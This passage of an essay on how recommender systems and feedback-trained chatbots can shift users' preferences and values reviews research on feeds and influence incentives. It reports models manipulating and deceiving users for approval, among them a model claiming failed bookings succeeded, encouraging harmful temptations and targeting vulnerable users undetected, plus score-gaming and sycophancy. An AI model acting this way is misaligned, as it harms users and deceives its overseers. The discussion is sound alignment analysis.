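Other researchers have redesigned feeds to reduce hostility. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts down users' feeds on X. Stray and colleagues report that the gap in warmth between the parties had narrowed by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale after ten days.

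Stray and colleagues then tested five alternative algorithms on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. One added news from ideologically varied sources, for example, and others promoted posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning. On average, the algorithms narrowed the gap by 1.5 points, about as much as it has typically widened in two and a half years. A broader index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, no larger than the immediate effect of a single campaign advertisement in the trials by Coppock and colleagues.

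The algorithms had no detectable effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. People became slightly more trusting of others in general, by 1.7 points out of 100. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so changing phone feeds as well might have had a larger effect. The altered feeds were still running during the last survey, so it is unknown whether the warmer feelings would last once the feeds returned to normal.

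Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues report a measure of general value priorities. Like advertising trials of single brands, their experiments can miss any influence that all feeds share. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook altogether reduced political polarization.

### When the feed changes instead of the user

People's behaviour on a feed can change for weeks even if their tastes stay the same. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a campaign that ran in spring 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform gave a random group of users a better chance of seeing a video in which a celebrity told them to go to sleep. Once one of these videos had appeared in a user's feed, the platform stopped promoting them to that user.

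The campaign backfired. In a sample of 200,000 people, only 18 per cent of the treated group received a reminder, but the group's late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher than the control group's during the campaign week. Eight weeks later, it was still 3.6 per cent higher.

Someone who looked only at hours of use might conclude that the reminders had given people a lasting taste for late-night videos. Luo and colleagues think it was mainly the algorithm that changed. It had rarely recommended celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them. When these people responded to a reminder, the algorithm learned that they liked such videos and began to recommend similar ones. To test this, the researchers split viewing into two parts:

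videos watched = videos recommended × share of recommended videos watched

The table gives an invented example for videos about games.

| | Recommended | Share watched | Watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| The feed changes | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| The user's taste changes | 10 | 80% | 8 |

In the platform's records, recommendations shifted for at least eight weeks towards categories that celebrity fans already tended to see, such as games and anime. People also watched a larger share of what the algorithm recommended in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrities. Luo and colleagues infer that the algorithm had become better at choosing videos within each category. This algorithm does not select live broadcasts, and the time people spent on those did not change, so they had probably not just become fonder of the platform.

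This explanation is plausible, but the records cannot prove it, because the algorithm also responds to changes in its users. Suppose a woman's taste for games grows, and she goes from watching 40 per cent of the game videos she sees to watching 80 per cent. The algorithm recommends more of them until she is back to watching 40 per cent. The records now look as though only the feed had changed, although her taste changed first.

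Luo and colleagues also expected recommendations to shift most for people who had seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between groups were no larger than chance would produce. The best argument for their view is that the campaign was so small. One short video about going to sleep is unlikely to give anyone a new taste for games, but an algorithm that has little data on whether someone likes celebrities could learn a lot from it.

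Researchers could separate the two explanations by choosing videos without regard to anyone's history and showing the same ones to both groups for a day. If the treated users still watch more videos about games, their tastes have probably changed.

Repeated adaptation may also narrow people's behaviour. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated shoppers and music listeners whose recommendation system regularly retrained on their choices. Each simulated person's consumption became less varied over time with every system tested. The simulated people followed rules the researchers had written, so the result does not show whether real people's tastes would narrow.

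A feed can also sustain a changed opinion. The people on X who started following conservative activists will keep seeing the activists' posts until they unfollow them, and their new views may last only as long as the posts keep coming. To test this, researchers could pay some of these users to go back to the accounts they followed before the experiment, then ask for their opinions again several months later.

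## What malleability means for AI trained on approval or well-being

Recommendation systems learn from clicks, and developers train many chatbots partly on people's ratings. A system can earn higher ratings by serving a user better or by misleading her about how well it has done. If her standards can change, it can also earn them by making her easier to please. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a gradual version of this, in which a personalised system's own objectives become part of what its users want.

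Training can produce such a change without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a common method of training on ratings, a program produces many responses and the training makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. If responses that change users score higher, training will make them more likely.

### A reward function that the AI can change

Most work on reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function, a rule that gives each action in each situation a score. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model, each step has three ingredients: the state of the world (s), the person's state of mind (θ) and the AI's action (a). Together these determine the next state of the world and the person's next state of mind. The score for an action is

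R_θ(s, a)

so the same action can score well with a person in one state of mind and badly with the same person in another. θ covers beliefs and emotions as well as values, which means that a change in θ need not be a change in values.

A developer who uses this model has to decide whose judgment counts. One option is to score each action by what the person thinks at the time and add up the scores. Carroll and colleagues call this "real-time reward" and argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks come close to doing this.

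In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone turns him back. Bob's original self scores being shown a conspiracy theory at −100, while his converted self scores it at +100. The table gives the running totals, assuming that leaving the original Bob alone scores 0.

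| Steps | Always leave Bob alone | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 800 |

Over more than two steps, the highest-scoring plan is to convert Bob and keep him converted, even though he would have objected at the start. Another example in the same paper is mathematically identical except that leaving the person alone scores 10 a step. This moves the break-even point from 2 steps to 2.2, so conversion still scores higher over three or more steps.

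This is an influence incentive, a feature of the objective that makes changing the user more rewarding than serving him as he is. Under Carroll and colleagues' formal test, an objective has this incentive if every plan that maximises it makes the person's state of mind develop differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing.

### When influence pays

Bob changes in one step, but terminal values may take much longer. Suppose that changing someone takes k steps and costs c per step compared with leaving him alone, and that every later step then gains g. Over a horizon of H steps, meaning the number of steps that the training takes into account, the total gain is

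(H − k) × g − k × c

which is positive when

H > k × (1 + c/g)

With k = 1 and c = g = 100, the threshold is 2, as in Bob's case. If the change takes 20 steps instead, the threshold is 40. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and the change between them cannot be undone. If the person's average score after the change would be higher than the best average possible without it, maximising real-time reward will lead to influence once the horizon is long enough.

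In this calculation, resistant values delay the incentive but do not remove it. However, the calculation assumes that the change lasts without upkeep, and many of the changes in earlier sections faded unless something sustained them. If upkeep subtracts m per step, g − m replaces g in the formula. With k = 20, c = g = 100 and m = 50, the threshold rises from 40 to 60, and if m is as large as g, influence is never worthwhile. Bob also needs constant upkeep, but for him m is 0 because his converted self enjoys it.

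The calculation also counts distant rewards as fully as immediate ones, whereas many training methods give them less weight. If each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, influence pays over an unlimited horizon only when

γ^k > c / (c + g)

With c = g and γ = 0.95, a change that takes 13 steps is worth making, but one that takes 20 steps never is. So if values are resistant enough, discounting can remove the incentive to change them.

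That would not necessarily protect the user, because beliefs and tastes may be easier to change. A single conversation can weaken a belief for months, but there is little evidence that one can do the same to a terminal value. If a belief takes one step to change and a value takes 20, with c = g in both cases, a system trained over ten steps has an incentive to change the belief but not the value. Over a long enough horizon, changing the value could become the better option if it yields more reward per step.

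### Whether the person can still object

How dangerous an influence incentive is depends partly on whether the person could later recognise the change and reject it.

| What the AI can change | Whether her later judgment is a check |
|---|---|
| Only beliefs and tastes | Yes, once she learns the truth, since she still judges by her old values |
| Values, slowly | At first, but less and less as the change accumulates |
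| Values, easily | No, because she judges the change by the values it gave her |

Suppose a chatbot falsely convinces a woman that her sister has been lying to her, and she cuts off contact. She still cares about her sister as much as before, so she will condemn what the chatbot did if she learns the truth. But she has to learn it from another source, and until then she may be quite satisfied, just as Claude's users tended to approve of conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. People can object to a change in their tastes without first having a false belief corrected. For example, someone who has come to love short videos can still decide that they take too much time from things she cares about more.

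Slow changes in values are harder to catch because each step is small. Suppose a woman's concern for equality falls by 0.02 standard deviations a month, and she would object to any fall of more than 0.1. If a researcher asks her each month about the latest change, she will never object, but after five years her concern will have fallen by 1.2. Comparing her concern with its starting level would reveal a fall of more than 0.1 within six months. But value questionnaires are too noisy to detect a change this small in one person, and values also drift for other reasons, so researchers would need to compare many users with similar people who did not use the system.

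If values change easily, even a perfectly informed user may approve of a change in her own. That change can then be judged only by standards outside her current outlook, such as what she used to want, what other people think, or how the change came about.

### What training on feedback has produced

In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot would learn to manipulate people if its training rewarded their approval. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by other language models. There were four kinds of conversation:

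- **Therapy.** Users described temptations such as drugs or violence, and the model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** When a ticket booking failed, the model learned to say that it had succeeded.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

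Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only 2 per cent of users willing to reward bad advice. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave them bad advice, while giving almost everyone else appropriate advice. This earns the highest score because each group gets the advice it rewards. It also makes the problem hard to detect, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change.

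Two safeguards helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up three-quarters of the total, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

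The simulated users had instructions that made them reward harmful answers, so the experiment does not show how often real people would do so. Williams and colleagues reply that the problem would arise even if only a small minority did. More importantly for the question of values, the model earned approval by exploiting desires and ignorance that the users already had. Nobody measured whether it changed what they cared about, and most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

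In a newer experiment at Meta, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a chatbot partly to win heart reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They randomly assigned users of Meta's assistant to a version with none of this training, a moderate amount or a large amount. Compared with no such training, the moderate amount raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7 per cent and the large amount by 28 per cent. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the large amount.

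The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Because people often use a heart to end a conversation, overtrained models also began adding needless farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This games the score but hardly manipulates users. The rise in hearts doesn't show whether users changed or only the chatbot did. Han and colleagues could have tested this by returning everyone to the original version after the experiment. If people who had used the cheerful version then gave more hearts than the others to the same kinds of answers, their standards would have changed.

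A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released the update because users who tried it liked it. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The episode is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer, but it doesn't show that users' values changed, since people enjoyed flattery long before chatbots existed.

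### Training for well-being instead

A developer could try to avoid these problems by training a system to improve users' well-being, whether or not they approve of its answers. The behavior this training would encourage depends on what well-being is. Philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of account. On the first, well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering. On the second, it consists of getting what one wants. On the third, some things are good for people whether or not they want them, possibly including knowledge, friendship and achievement.

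The second account, that well-being is getting what one wants, has a well-known difficulty. In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. On this account, the fox becomes better off without getting any grapes, because it no longer wants them. The philosopher Jon Elster took the fable as his model in *Sour Grapes* (1983), where he used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people unconsciously adjust to what they can get. He distinguished this adjustment from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics advised.

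An AI system could exploit this to raise its score without changing a person's circumstances. Suppose a woman wants ten things and has four of them. If the score is the share of her desires that are satisfied, the system can raise it from 40 to 80 per cent by persuading her to stop wanting five of the things she lacks. If the score is the number of satisfied desires, the system can raise it from 4 to 14 by giving her ten new desires that are easy to satisfy.

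Many defenders of the desire account count only the desires a person would keep if she were fully informed. That rules out the fox's new preference if it rests on a false belief about the grapes, but not a change in terminal values. A woman who no longer cares about music for its own sake could learn every relevant fact and still not want to play. Donald Bruckner, a philosopher who defends many adaptive preferences as rational, proposes asking whether the person endorses the preference. This test is reasonable for someone who has come to terms with an illness, but less reliable if an AI system has influenced what she endorses as well as what she prefers.

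The table compares the accounts in a case where an AI system persuades a woman to give up an ambition she is unlikely to achieve.

| Account of well-being | Whether she is better off | Influence that would raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Yes, if she feels better | Making her enjoy whatever is available |
| Desire satisfaction | Yes, if the share of satisfied desires is what counts | Removing unmet desires |
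| Objective list | Not merely because she wants less | Getting her to pursue what is on the list |

An objective list therefore removes the incentive to make people want less, but it can create an incentive to pressure them. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI system can get him to drink two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. If health is on the list and peace of mind is not, this counts as a success. Adding autonomy to the list would help, but someone would still have to decide how large a gain in health justifies a loss of autonomy.

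Measurement is another problem, whichever account of well-being is right. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) defines its goal as a person's true well-being, including both flourishing and satisfied preferences, but notes that a system can only estimate this from behaviour, feedback and language. If the estimate comes from asking users how satisfied they are, a system can raise it by lowering users' expectations, even if the developer had an objective list in mind.

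An AI model's stated concern for its users isn't much reassurance either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so these appeals may not have affected the advice. But they show that a developer could find a model's reasoning full of concern for the user and still have a harmful model.

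### Holding the AI to what people wanted at the start

If changed preferences cause the problem, developers could ignore them and score every action by what the person wanted at the beginning. This would protect Bob if he didn't start out as a conspiracy theorist. But if he was already one when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and if he later recovered by chance, it would try to convert him back. Asking him every year what he wants wouldn't necessarily help, because the system would have kept him wanting the same things.

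*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a personalised assistant can make a similar mistake by treating the preferences it currently infers as a fixed target. The harm would be greatest for young people. For example, an assistant that held Dutch Millennials to their 2008 priorities would have spent the next 12 years resisting their growing concern for security, an ordinary part of adult development. The same method would also lead an assistant to resist a prejudiced person becoming less prejudiced.

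A system scored by a person's initial preferences can still influence that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although poetry would make him unhappy. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even after he comes to hate it.

### Short horizons

Developers could also train a system to consider only the next response or two. In Bob's case, a horizon of one step removes the incentive, and resistant values should be even safer. But some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but later makes the user trust the recommendations less. Only a system with a longer horizon takes that loss into account, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

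Flattery can also arise under a short horizon. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said of its failed update that "we focused too much on short-term feedback". The manipulation that Williams and colleagues found also took only an exchange or two. A short horizon therefore best protects whatever changes most slowly, which probably includes terminal values, and least protects beliefs and passing impulses. It also makes a system less useful for anything that takes time, such as teaching.

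### Penalties for influence

A more direct remedy is to limit how far a system may change people. Kanwal and Tran propose comparing users' preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, such as no intervention. If Δ_t is the distance between the two average preferences at step t, the system must satisfy

Δ_t ≤ δ at every step, and Δ_0 + Δ_1 + … + Δ_T ≤ B

where δ limits how far preferences may be from the baseline at any one time, B limits the total over the whole period, and T is the last step.

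These limits would catch a large, uniform shift, but they can miss shifts in opposite directions. If a chatbot makes half of its users care more about equality and the other half care less by the same amount, Δ is zero when the developer averages over all of them. In the total, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations that lasts 100 weeks also counts the same as a shift of 1 standard deviation that lasts ten. Even a slight change for the better would eventually use up the whole allowance if it lasted.

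The choice of baseline matters even more. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an AI tutor might be compared with a human tutor rather than with no teaching. They also admit that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where people's preferences already involve harm, as with addiction, discrimination or violence. A strict penalty would discourage a system from helping an addict stop wanting a drug.

Another of their conditions is that the person would endorse what happened, given her preferences at the end. This could allow good changes that she would have resisted at first. But it offers little protection if the system has shaped those preferences, so it depends on the other limits working.

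Carroll and colleagues consider a stricter rule: a system may act only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. Nobody could then say that the system had made things worse by their own standards. However, the original Bob and the converted Bob disagree about everything, so the only permitted policy is to leave him alone. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often lead to inaction in real situations, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness. Each of the eight objectives they compared either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be of much use.

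### Which changes are legitimate

People mostly care about what kind of influence an AI has, but every remedy so far considers only the influence's size or timing. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge while tired, but once she has energy, she is glad of it and wants more. The scores are the same as Bob's, so any rule based only on scores must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob.

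The missing information may be how the change comes about. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann judges legitimacy by how far the person determines the change herself. The change easily passes this test when a woman comes to care about animals after months of reading and argument, but not when a man's feed gradually removes everything that might make him reconsider. This test can allow values to develop, which is difficult with the other remedies.

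It is hard to apply, though, because people can misjudge how much of a change was their own doing, like the Swedes who gave reasons for political answers they had never chosen. A chatbot could steer a user to a conclusion with leading questions, and she would probably feel she had thought it through herself.

Self-determination is also a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how much is enough. Nearly everyone acquires values they didn't choose from parents, teachers and friends, so a strict standard would make most upbringings illegitimate. A lenient standard might allow a chatbot to influence millions of people at once in any way a charismatic friend could.

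*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) applies a similar distinction to training data. It suggests giving more weight to people's later answers when their moral judgments change through deliberation, and using training methods that are less sensitive to noise when the judgments merely fluctuate. A developer therefore has to know why an answer changed. A third round of questions, like the one Kiley and Vaisey used, can help to distinguish lasting change from fluctuation, but it can't show whether a change came from reflection or manipulation, since both kinds may last.

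Developers could learn more by recording what happened between the answers. They could check whether the user had seen the strongest opposing arguments, whether the system's factual claims were true, and whether she knew it was trying to persuade her. They could also offer her a month without the system and then ask her again. These checks don't settle which changes are legitimate, but a change that passes all of them is much harder to attribute to deception or constant reinforcement.

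### If terminal values cannot change

Someone who thinks terminal values are fixed may find much of this worry exaggerated. (This has to be a claim about people, since it would predict nothing if "terminal" simply meant unchangeable.) On this view, an AI system could mislead Bob about conspiracies, but it could not make him stop caring about the truth if he cared about it for its own sake. He could always use his later, better-informed judgment as a check, and no system could permanently turn people into willing supporters of a future they would now reject.

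*Partial value takeover without world takeover*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a great deal can go wrong without any change in terminal values. It allows that people may have had the same deep values throughout history, but their surface preferences have varied enormously, from opera to rock music and from large shared houses to quiet flats. The essay argues that an AI system with unusual goals could advance those goals by making videos, spreading slang or taking certain values for granted in conversations with billions of people. Influencing surface preferences would be enough if the system's goals depended only on what people happen to like or want as a means to something else.

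The effects of propaganda support this reply. Broadcasts in Rwanda contributed to mass killing, although there is no clear evidence that they changed listeners' terminal values. A person with admirable, unchangeable values can still do terrible things if she has false beliefs about who threatens her family.

The essay points out that not every change on the surface is harmful. If people enjoy talking to each other, and AI systems gradually alter the symbols they use, everyone might be better off. Fixed terminal values would also make harmful changes easier to reverse, because accurate information could turn people against what they had been led to support. But people would need sources of information that the same AI systems do not control, and accurate information cannot undo what people did in the meantime.
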